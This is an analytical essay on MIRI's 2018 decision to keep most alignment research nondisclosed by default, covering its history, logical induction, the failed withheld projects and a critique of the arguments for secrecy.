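# Nondisclosed-by-default alignment research and its cost to outside scrutiny

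## Background: MIRI, its research and how AI safety work gets checked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. From 2013 it mainly did technical research, much of it mathematical, and at first it published its papers openly. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Research under such a rule is "nondisclosed by default". How much the rule limited outside scrutiny depends on what kind of research this was and how outsiders could check it before the rule.

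### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to making such AI safe. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, wrote in its 2016 explanation of its first grant to MIRI that for several years the institute mostly wrote for the public, tried to persuade influential thinkers and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and made technical research its main work.

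MIRI was small, spending $1.65 million in 2015 and just under $2.1 million in 2017. By then its income was well above its spending. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), it raised about $5.85 million that year from 745 contributors, some 42% of it in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 in 2016 and then $3.75 million over three years. The second grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). The rest came from a few large cryptocurrency donors, some smaller grants and several hundred other people. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a review of MIRI's mathematics papers, which a foundation can do but an individual donor hardly can.

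MIRI's work changed as the money came in. In 2017 it started projects that relied much more on programming, and the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) set a goal of adding around ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. According to MIRI (2025), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the most in 2020, when its team was largest. It has since moved most of its effort to public communication and policy, and keeps only a small amount of technical research in house.

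MIRI has never been part of a university. Open Philanthropy placed it in the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and called it "not a part of mainstream academia". The problems it studied often fell between academic subfields, so few people had the background to judge its work. Still, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published a paper in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on theorem proving, and in 2017 MIRI researchers presented at meetings on the theory of rationality, formal epistemology and AI ethics. MIRI advertised freedom from writing grant proposals as one of the attractions of working there. Its staff also didn't need publications to get and keep their jobs, as university researchers do, so MIRI could largely choose whether to publish.

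### Alignment, capabilities and the traffic between them

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, such as developing a test that reveals when a model is hiding its mistakes. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer, for example by finding a cheaper way to train the same model. Plenty of work is hard to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully aligns it better with its users but also makes it more useful, so more people will want to build such a model.

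Alignment is a broad label. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a survey by Kirchner and colleagues that sorted the literature into five clusters. One covers experiments on AI agents, often in simulated environments. Another covers language models and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained system. MIRI's speciality belongs to a more theoretical cluster, which includes attempts to build frameworks that could guide other alignment research.

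Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used two comparisons to discuss whether theory of this kind could accidentally make AI more powerful, in the 2018 post that announced the new policy. The harmless case is interval arithmetic, in which a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through a calculation, instead of rounding each number, so that the user knows how large the error can be. Inventing this took careful thought, but it makes no computer faster. If alignment insights are like that, researchers should spread them as widely as they can. The troubling case is probability theory. A programmer can build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, yet probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning. An alignment insight of that sort might, years later, speed up the systems it was supposed to make safe.

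Soares worried that a researcher may not be able to tell at the time which sort of insight they have. His comparisons show that the worry is coherent but not how often it comes true, and he gave no example of a MIRI result that had made AI more capable.

### Agent Foundations and logical induction

Agent Foundations is MIRI's mathematical research programme on how idealised agents reason and decide. An "agent" here is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them to reach a goal. Textbook models tend to put the agent outside its world, as a chess player is outside the board, so the agent never has to reason about itself. A real AI system would be a program on a machine inside the world it reasons about. It would be much smaller than that world, and it might be able to inspect and rewrite itself.

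In 2017 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant divided the resulting puzzles into four areas. Decision theory concerns how an agent should choose when it is part of the situation it is predicting. Work on embedded world-models concerns how an agent can represent a world too large for it to model in full. Robust delegation is about handing a task to another agent, such as an AI system or an improved successor, and having grounds to trust it. Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own. Garrabrant's team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue its work independently (MIRI, 2024).

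MIRI's research aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", and MIRI did not expect the answers to serve as blueprints. By deconfusion, he meant getting to the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. For example, at ten he asked what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. By twenty he had learned concepts from later mathematicians that cleared up his confusion.

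*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addressed one such confusion. Mathematicians routinely think that an unproved statement is probably true. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires them to give that claim a probability of zero. The theory describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of everything they know.

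Their solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day $n$ represents a probability of 50% that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to $D_n$, the finite set of statements it has proved by day $n$. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on each day's prices. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit over time while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" means under some assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with $D_n$. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if, roughly, the time it needs to compute its day-$n$ strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

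This condition has many consequences. Suppose that nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of $\pi$, and that the market keeps pricing "the $n$th digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader can sell that share for digit after digit, paying out a dollar about one time in ten and earning about 20 cents a share on average, forever. A logical inductor doesn't allow such profits, so its price has to settle near 10 cents. Similarly, if the price of some statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying low and selling high, so the prices of a logical inductor must converge. The paper's central theorem is that logical inductors exist, meaning that for any theorem prover, there is an algorithm that produces such prices.

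Nobody is going to run the algorithm, because it uses its resources badly and its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor guarantees about how soon they arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares valued it as a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down even in principle a few years earlier. A reader can accept every theorem in the paper and still doubt that it will help to make an AI system safe. The available ways of checking are much better at establishing whether the result is correct than whether it matters for safety.

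### Who can check what

Outside scrutiny is the examination of a claim by competent people who do not depend on those who make it. MIRI's grading of its own work, though sometimes candid, does not count, because it shows how satisfied MIRI was with its progress. In its review of 2017, MIRI scored its public research from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable") and compared the scores with its predictions from March of that year. It gave robust delegation a 4 after predicting a 1. Embedded world-models, which had scored 5 in each of the previous two years, received the 2 that MIRI had predicted.

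A preprint, a paper posted online without waiting for a journal, requires the least work from everyone involved. It can still contain everything a checker needs to verify a theorem. The logical induction preprint sets out the definitions, the algorithm and the proofs over more than 120 pages, and a patient reader with the right training can go through them line by line without help from anyone at MIRI. But nobody is obliged to do this, so the existence of a preprint is no evidence that anyone competent has read it.

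In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few experts, usually anonymous, who judge whether it is correct, new and worth publishing. They need a finished paper that fits the venue, and MIRI had trouble meeting both requirements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of logical induction, omits the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the preprint. An expert with only the short paper could judge whether the definitions made sense and whether the theorems would be interesting if true, but could not check whether they were true.

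Soares complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose message was "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". He admitted that the papers he wrote for academic publication explained the original confusion badly. A referee of such a paper checks a theorem and may never see the claim that MIRI cared about most.

That sort of claim is better suited to forums, chiefly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post ideas and argue in the comments. A forum post can be half finished, as long as a stranger can understand it well enough to object. This makes forums the natural place to argue about whether a line of research is useful, and some of that argument took place in public in 2017, when Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote up his thoughts on MIRI's research direction and Soares replied. The drawback is that commenters are self-selected.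 A subtle proof may get no replies while a provocative opinion gets fifty, and the lack of replies could mean that readers agreed, were bored or didn't follow the post.

Replication means someone independent getting the same result again. For a theorem, that means working through the proof, but for MIRI's wider programme it is less clear what there is to replicate. *Agent foundations* compares the subject to computer science, where once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they "no longer had to check with reality" to make progress on important questions. If the comparison is right, an outsider could reproduce every derivation and still not know whether the starting definition was a good one. The definition of computation looks sound now because of decades of working computers, and nobody has built anything comparable on logical inductors.

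The projects that MIRI began in 2017 involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions. To replicate that work, an outsider would need the code, the experimental set-up and an explanation of each experiment's purpose. Soares told potential recruits that they would quickly learn from the work whether they were right, because a program either passes its automatic checks or doesn't, and the same is true of having a proof. An outsider would need the code or the proof to apply the same tests.

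Funders can ask for things that the reader of a preprint cannot, such as unpublished drafts, staff time or a private presentation. Before its first grant, Open Philanthropy picked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's papers, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. But none of the eight academics reviewed logical induction, one of the five results MIRI put forward in 2016. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked the foundation to keep it confidential. Dewey and one of the advisers, Paul Christiano, wrote reviews based on a presentation. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, later recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, which may explain the request. Once the paper was public, a well-regarded machine learning researcher reviewed the work very favourably, and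 Open Philanthropy cited that review as a main reason for its larger 2017 grant.

A grant is still hard for outsiders to interpret as evidence of research quality. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research. Its reasons included that MIRI had done a lot to publicise the alignment problem early on, and that MIRI's senior staff deserved something for all the time they had put into the review. Open Philanthropy published these reasons at length, but a donor who knew only that a serious foundation had funded MIRI could not have guessed them.

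## What the 2018 policy said and what became of it

Nate Soares announced the policy on 22 November 2018, in a long post that was also a pitch to software engineers. Several other MIRI staff helped write the post, but he endorsed all of it. From then on, most results found at MIRI would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Such a decision would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside", so someone normally had to name a way in which publishing a result would make AI safer, even if the result seemed harmless.

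### What kind of secrecy this was

MIRI publicly announced the rule, named the people whose ideas had led to the new work, and described the work's general themes. The word "most" in the rule left room for publication, and Soares wrote that the findings would eventually have to reach the wider world to be of any use.

But he set no date for this. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often gives the maker a fixed period to repair it, then publishes. Publication under that kind of embargo needs no further decision, whereas a result at MIRI stayed internal unless someone acted to release it. Soares warned of "potentially very long delays", because it can take years to see where an idea leads.

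The policy also differed from a trade secret, which is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it. Soares compared MIRI to start-ups in "stealth mode", but he liked stealth mode because it helped people concentrate. MIRI had nothing to sell, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work. He also wanted the option of sharing particular findings with other closed safety groups, whereas companies don't usually plan to share trade secrets with competitors.

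The policy is much harder to separate from simply not writing things up. Every research group has results in notebooks, but a colleague who asks about them will usually get an answer. MIRI's rule covered conversation as well as papers, and Soares expected to share less with visitors and researchers elsewhere. But he also thought explaining early work to outsiders took time away from research, so many results would have stayed in notebooks under any policy. In the same post, he said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, one of the robust delegation puzzles about trusting a successor. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he wasn't putting much time into papers. MIRI (2019) still called the paper forthcoming in its review of 2018, published that May.

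That result was late, and Soares was happy to tell everyone it existed. In other cases, an outsider would notice only that MIRI had published nothing on some question. MIRI might have thought the answer was dangerous or not worth writing up, or it might not have had an answer.

### What MIRI said about the withheld projects

The rule applied to most of MIRI's research, but the best-known withheld work is a group of engineering-heavy projects that MIRI began in 2017. They grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had started work on a predecessor about three years before the announcement. Soares said that MIRI would not distribute the technical details "anytime soon", and described the themes instead.

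The most ambitious line of research was a search for new foundations for optimisation. Developers train most of today's AI systems by gradient descent. They measure how wrong the system's output is, adjust each of its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this a huge number of times. This works very well, but nobody chooses what the resulting numbers mean, so it is hard to tell what the finished system is aiming at. MIRI wanted an equally general method that people could understand and direct from the start. It was not trying to match existing methods on speed or ease of use.

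MIRI was also looking for parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition", meaning roughly that a person could look at part of the system and see what thinking it was doing. Older AI programs made of hand-written symbols and rules have some of this transparency, but Soares didn't want to go back to them. Finally, MIRI was running experiments on alignment problems that he didn't name but described as deeper than any previously put into a computational environment.

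Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language that draws heavily on mathematics. Before a Haskell program runs, the computer checks that its parts fit together, and MIRI's staff often thought about their code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such checks. Soares said one question they hoped to answer was whether there is a watertight way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

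Readers could learn from all this what MIRI hoped for and which programming language it was using, but not a single definition, algorithm or experimental result. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong page that linked to the announcement, Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. Steiner pointed out that anything able to classify pictures of cats will be complicated, and suggested building it from reusable units small enough for a person to think about. This was a reasonable guess, but readers could not tell from the announcement whether MIRI had tried the idea, rejected it or never thought of it.

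Publishing the details, including the code, would have let a sceptic say what was wrong with the work, but it would not have settled whether the work was valuable. Soares conceded that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments at the time and that concrete demonstrations supported it "only weakly". He also told readers who were unexcited by logical induction that the new work probably wouldn't excite them either.

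### Exceptions and public work

MIRI made its clearest exception for Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI. He worked on inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system ends up with the goals its developers trained it to have. Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his research would "remain public by default", and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception. He would still review results for possible harm, but would try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk.

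A reply under his post, probably by Soares, explained that the policy was supposed to let a research programme be public without "a bunch of bureaucracy" if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. The writer worried that people used to publishing would decide too quickly that something was obviously safe. The announcement had described a much stricter arrangement for MIRI's closed retreats and research rooms. Ideas from these would be released, if at all, only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Neither description gave anyone outside MIRI a say.

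One person could also work on both open and closed projects. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who joined in 2018, mostly worked on making programming languages reliable and fast. He later explained that some of this work didn't seem to work "behind closed doors" because it needed a lot of outside feedback. He sometimes helped with the closed projects when they related to something he knew about.

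MIRI also continued to publish theory in 2018 and afterwards. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, appeared in 2018 and presented the puzzles of the Agent Foundations programme as aspects of one problem, that an agent is part of its own environment. The usual model of an agent assumes that the agent and its environment are separate things that persist over time, with a fixed channel between them for observations and actions. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020) instead treated that separation as dependent on how one divides up a physical situation. In the same year, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Outsiders with the right training can check this work, as they can the logical induction paper.

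MIRI's published work was also a poor guide to the rest of its research. According to MIRI (2020), most of its other research programmes were nondisclosed by default as well, and its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". A reader's opinion of *Cartesian Frames*, good or bad, was therefore no reason to think the same of the Haskell projects.

About six months after it was announced, the policy also ended the predictions that went with MIRI's yearly scores for its public research. For 2018, Garrabrant had predicted a 3 for embedded world-models and gave it a 1. Decision theory and robust delegation each scored one point below his predictions, while subsystem alignment and a miscellaneous category matched them. MIRI explained that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress.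 It made no predictions for 2019 because it was too hard to say what it would disclose. Although MIRI was scoring its own work, the predictions were public and could turn out wrong.

### First reactions

Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous research. AI researchers normally posted their papers as free preprints, and Axios described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it "generates data for the community about what the consequences are". OpenAI had written in its charter that it also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, and Clark said that it was still at an early stage of working out how.

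On LessWrong, Ben Pace thought the policy made sense for an organisation that cared only about making research progress, as MIRI said it did for the next few years, but was a very bad strategy for building up the field. TurnTrout, a commenter planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims, said it would be frustrating to spend years duplicating insights that MIRI already had. Donald Hobson worried about students who might join MIRI in five years and would prepare by reading its current work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe, since the keenest students would read them.

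Both MIRI and its critics expected the policy to have drawbacks. Soares listed slower recruitment, less feedback and more difficulty raising money among the drawbacks, which he called "substantial". He was betting that faster research would more than make up for them.

### From steady progress to failure

MIRI's early reports were encouraging but vague. In May 2019 it described the previous year's progress on the new projects as "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but also as significantly slower than it would have liked. It partly blamed the usual difficulties of software development for the slow pace.

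By December the tone was a little less enthusiastic. In the post that opened its end-of-year fundraiser, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been "slower than expected" but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He said he felt less confused each week, and gave the example of realising that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already, but he expected some "reasonably soon".

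It is hard to say how a reader should have judged this. Soares was candid about his disappointment, and in theoretical work years can pass between large results. But the evidence for progress was his sense of becoming less confused, and people can feel that way when they are going in the wrong direction. He didn't name the three problems or say how order theory helped. Meanwhile, MIRI was growing based on its expectations. It had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, and planned to hire around ten more by the end of 2021. Its budget rose from about $6 million in 2019 to a projected $6.8 million for 2020.

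A year later, MIRI reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts there. He didn't know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been flawed. Part of the reason for giving up was that he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and the project was moving too slowly to meet it. Some of the staff left MIRI, some moved to other experiments and some tried to rescue the work. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

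This is unusually frank for an organisation describing its largest research effort. But it describes a loss of confidence, and MIRI did not report a false theorem or a failed experiment. Another team might succeed with the same ideas if MIRI's execution was at fault, but should avoid them if the theory was flawed, and it would help a great deal to know where the flaw was. Outsiders could not tell whether the execution or the theory was at fault without seeing the theory and the code.

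MIRI therefore provided little of the data Clark had hoped for. It was a single case, with no open version of the same project for comparison. Soares did not include secrecy among the possible causes of failure, although bad execution could include missing a mistake that an outside reader would have caught. The project might also have gone even more slowly in public, as Soares would presumably have expected.

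### After 2020

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI continued to support the research begun in 2017, but on a smaller scale, according to Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023.

Nondisclosure also continued in at least one later project. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a small team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. The team worked on theory, so its experience is little direct evidence about the Haskell projects. Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but they needed Soares's approval to share his outside the team. Because the team's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, it was often unclear whose idea was whose, and the members shared very little. Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team because he considered it close to insights that could make AI more capable.

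Kwa thought the team had been too cautious about sharing its research. When the team discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, found the secrecy basically reasonable and valued Soares's mentoring highly. But he too called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

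By then MIRI was turning to policy and public communication. Bourgon said the aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments. The Agent Foundations team, which had produced much of MIRI's public work, left that June. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, but Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that this kind of research would produce significant results soon enough.

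Soares had given a similar reason for abandoning the 2017 projects. MIRI's most open programme and its most closed one had both seemed too slow to its leaders, which is some evidence against blaming secrecy for the failure. The evidence is weak because the same few people made both judgements, and outsiders could examine only one of the programmes.

The new strategy also made the secrecy more awkward. In 2018 MIRI could accept that outsiders would understand its work less, partly because it was no longer trying to persuade people, but persuasion was now its main job. It argued in part that alignment research had made little progress compared with what was needed, and Bourgon included MIRI's own research in that judgement. MIRI made many other arguments in public, but a sceptic could not examine its largest research effort to see whether progress was slow because of the problem itself or because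 of MIRI's approach.

As of December 2026, MIRI does not appear to have released the withheld work or a technical account of why it failed. It is difficult to be sure, because MIRI said in 2020 that it might carry some of the ideas into later plans in a different form, so parts of them could have appeared under another name. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI staff member listed a "2020/2021 research push (that didn't pan out)" among the things past donations had paid for. The dates don't match the 2017 projects, so the staff member may have been referring to them loosely or to something else.

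Kwa became less worried about sharing most things after a year without impressive results, because ideas that hadn't helped their inventors were unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous AI. That is a reasonable argument for releasing failed work, but MIRI's leaders may have seen the 2017 work differently, since they still had some hope for the theory in 2020 and a theory that might work might also be dangerous. It is also possible that nobody wanted to spend months writing up a project they had given up on.

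## MIRI's case for withholding, premise by premise

In the announcement, Nate Soares gave several reasons for the policy, and some of them would hold even if none of MIRI's results were dangerous. He said he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, and that he wasn't offering an argument that would make any rational person choose the same. But he was also asking engineers to move to Berkeley and work under the policy, so it seems fair to treat his reasons as an argument and see how well it holds up. It has five premises:

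1. Alignment insights may speed up capabilities research, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.
2. Researchers think more freely when they know that nobody will share what they come up with.
3. Early results are of little use to outsiders.
4. Waiting keeps options open, because MIRI can publish a result later but can't take it back.
5. Time is short, so MIRI should do whatever makes its research go fastest.

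### 1. Alignment insights may speed up capabilities

Soares's contrast between interval arithmetic and probability theory is about what other people do with an idea after publication. Interval arithmetic can tell a user that the square root of a number between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3, but it makes no computer faster, so its inventor has no reason to hide it. Soares thought that if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should want capabilities researchers to adopt and build on them, which secrecy would prevent. If they were more like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, he thought it "much less clear" that wide release would do good.

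MIRI was worried that ordinary researchers who meant no harm might read an alignment paper and learn a better way to build powerful systems. Axios, however, reported the policy alongside worries about malicious uses of AI.

The danger also depends on MIRI succeeding. Soares expected most of MIRI's impact to come from scenarios in which it has a principled theory of optimisation that it can teach to AI researchers. Such a theory would probably help people build powerful AI as well as safe AI. But an outsider who doubts that the research will succeed should also doubt that it is dangerous. When MIRI judged in 2020 that its 2017 projects had "largely failed", the case for hiding their results weakened.

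The case for withholding also depends on what it takes to build smarter-than-human AI. A commenter on Bensinger's post, rk, described two possibilities. Perhaps intelligence requires many fundamental insights and making it safe requires similar ones, in which case researchers should be careful about sharing them. Or perhaps developers can build it with existing methods, and research on aligning those systems wouldn't help anyone trying to build a different kind of system. rk wondered whether someone who was unsure could support secrecy for the first kind of research and openness for the second, which seems consistent. Soares allowed that the easiest way to build smarter-than-human AI, aligned or not, might use descendants of today's deep learning. In that case, MIRI's work might make alignment possible without making AI arrive much sooner.

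The alignment researcher Beren argues in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) that people who think they have a dangerous idea are often wrong. (An infohazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information.) Beren had heard many people describe their ideas as extremely hazardous. When he later learned what the ideas were, he found that machine learning researchers had published them years earlier, with mixed results. He thought secrecy helped to cause the mistake. Someone who doesn't intend to pursue an idea has little reason to do a tedious literature search or run experiments, so they never find out that the idea is old or doesn't work. Even if they search and find nothing, a few doctoral students may have tried the idea, failed and had no way to publish the failure.

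Beren wanted people to call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it works on real systems at scale, advances capabilities more than the median paper at a leading machine learning conference, isn't already known and has no particular use for safety. MIRI's work could hardly have met these conditions, since it was mostly theoretical and aimed entirely at safety. But probability theory would also have failed them for most of its history, because there were no neural networks to test it on. The conditions would cover a trick that makes training cheaper next month, but Soares was worried about ideas whose uses take years to appear. Beren's evidence also comes from his own experience, so it includes only the secrets that people eventually told him, and the ones he never heard may have been better.

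On the team that Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023, the worry covered a way of thinking as well as results. Kwa describes a fear that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset that was good for both alignment and capabilities. If team members discussed their work with other alignment researchers, the mindset might spread through that community and reach OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. Each step is possible, but Kwa thought the team didn't have enough evidence to believe this. If the danger lies in how the team's members think, it is also hard to see how anyone could remove it from their work before publishing.

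### 2. Researchers think more freely behind closed doors

This premise would support some secrecy even if every result turned out to be harmless. Soares reported that many MIRI researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. Many ideas near alignment were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", so people were avoiding a large area that might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. MIRI then tried closed retreats and closed research rooms, where everyone knew the conversation would stay private. People reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea and decide whether it was safe only when someone wanted to publish it.

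This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Soares didn't say how many retreats there were or name a result that depended on privacy. Retreats also take people away from email and meetings, which might broaden anyone's thinking. And MIRI had partly created the problem by encouraging its researchers to be conservative about danger, since they would have needed less privacy if they had worried less.

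Some readers recognised the problem, though. Davidmanheim, commenting under Bensinger's post, said that people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent some threats, in case they give someone the idea, and that keeping what you think apart from what you say has a real downside. Ben Pace was more struck by Soares's claim that privacy helps people focus. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone in the 1940s taught him to rely on his own judgement instead of the consensus. Soares didn't consider focus a major reason for the policy, and Grothendieck is an example of solitude more than of secrecy, since a researcher can work alone for three years and then publish everything.

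Working in private also helps only if the researchers can talk to each other. Jessica Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, described an office where they often couldn't. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account covers the period before the announcement. She wrote that many of her colleagues worked on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that they were on one. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing this openly could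 make it arrive sooner.

Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was reasonable. Some compared it with military and intelligence work, where employees learn only what they need for their own jobs, because even trustworthy people occasionally slip up and can't leak what they don't know. Others thought the rule was a bad fit for MIRI, whose few researchers already understood the danger and needed to be as productive as possible. Taylor objected that the rule protected very little, because it hid who was working on a secret project, and nobody could learn how to build an AI from that. People could have said they were on a secret project without saying which one, and it is hard to see what MIRI gained by forbidding even this.

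Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood on some specific claims. The examples he gave there were about other matters. In a longer exchange, he recalled that various researchers had wanted to do closed research and had then argued at length about whether to keep the results, the direction of the research or even the list of participants private. He had told them to come to him if they were having trouble, hoping to get everyone back to work. Taylor remembered hearing about the rule at a meeting as something decided from above. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She accepted that not everyone remembered the rule.

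The two accounts differ on whether this was an order or an attempt to end an argument, but in both, researchers spent time working out what they could say to their own colleagues. In the dialogue with Kwa, an interviewer said that past MIRI employees had complained that they couldn't think clearly about a problem when they could see only part of it, and Kwa had heard similar complaints. These reports are second-hand, but they fit what Beren saw in organisations with similar rules, where people who couldn't discuss their work with colleagues became isolated and lost the chance to catch mistakes by explaining it aloud.

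The reports from the retreats therefore support keeping one group's conversations private from outsiders, but not keeping colleagues' projects private from each other. MIRI seems to have done both, at least for a time.

### 3. Early results are of little use to outsiders

Soares illustrated this premise with electromagnetism. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams to convey an intuition that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines of equations. Most practical scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most of MIRI's current research was, at best, like the notes. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction. When he talked to people who had read some of MIRI's papers, he kept finding that they had deeply misunderstood why MIRI was doing the research. He concluded that they weren't getting much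 out of it anyway.

But Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, as Soares himself says. Unlike most scientists, Maxwell couldn't have waited to read it, and nobody could have picked him out in advance, since he was born in 1831, the year Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction.

In a comment under Bensinger's post, Donald Hobson said he thought smarter-than-human AI was probably far enough off that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs in alignment were not yet researchers. He argued that reading MIRI's work would let them find out whether they could do similar research, and that they would enter the field having already spent years thinking along the right lines.

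TurnTrout, who worried about duplicating MIRI's insights in a dissertation, still thought the policy was possibly beneficial. Duplicated work can help catch errors. Another commenter under Bensinger's post said that NASA has three teams write the same software independently and uses the majority result, since all three versions are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. The commenter suggested having several independent AI safety teams for the same reason. But NASA's method depends on comparing the three answers, and if TurnTrout and MIRI had reached opposite conclusions about the same question, neither would have known.

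The NASA commenter also pointed out that MIRI used the word "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing its environment to suit its preferences. He thought these had little in common, and that treating them as the same thing was confusing MIRI unnecessarily. He may have been wrong, but this is the sort of confusion MIRI was trying to clear up, and he raised it in response to a post that contained no technical results. Publishing early research may therefore help the researchers even if outsiders gain little from it.

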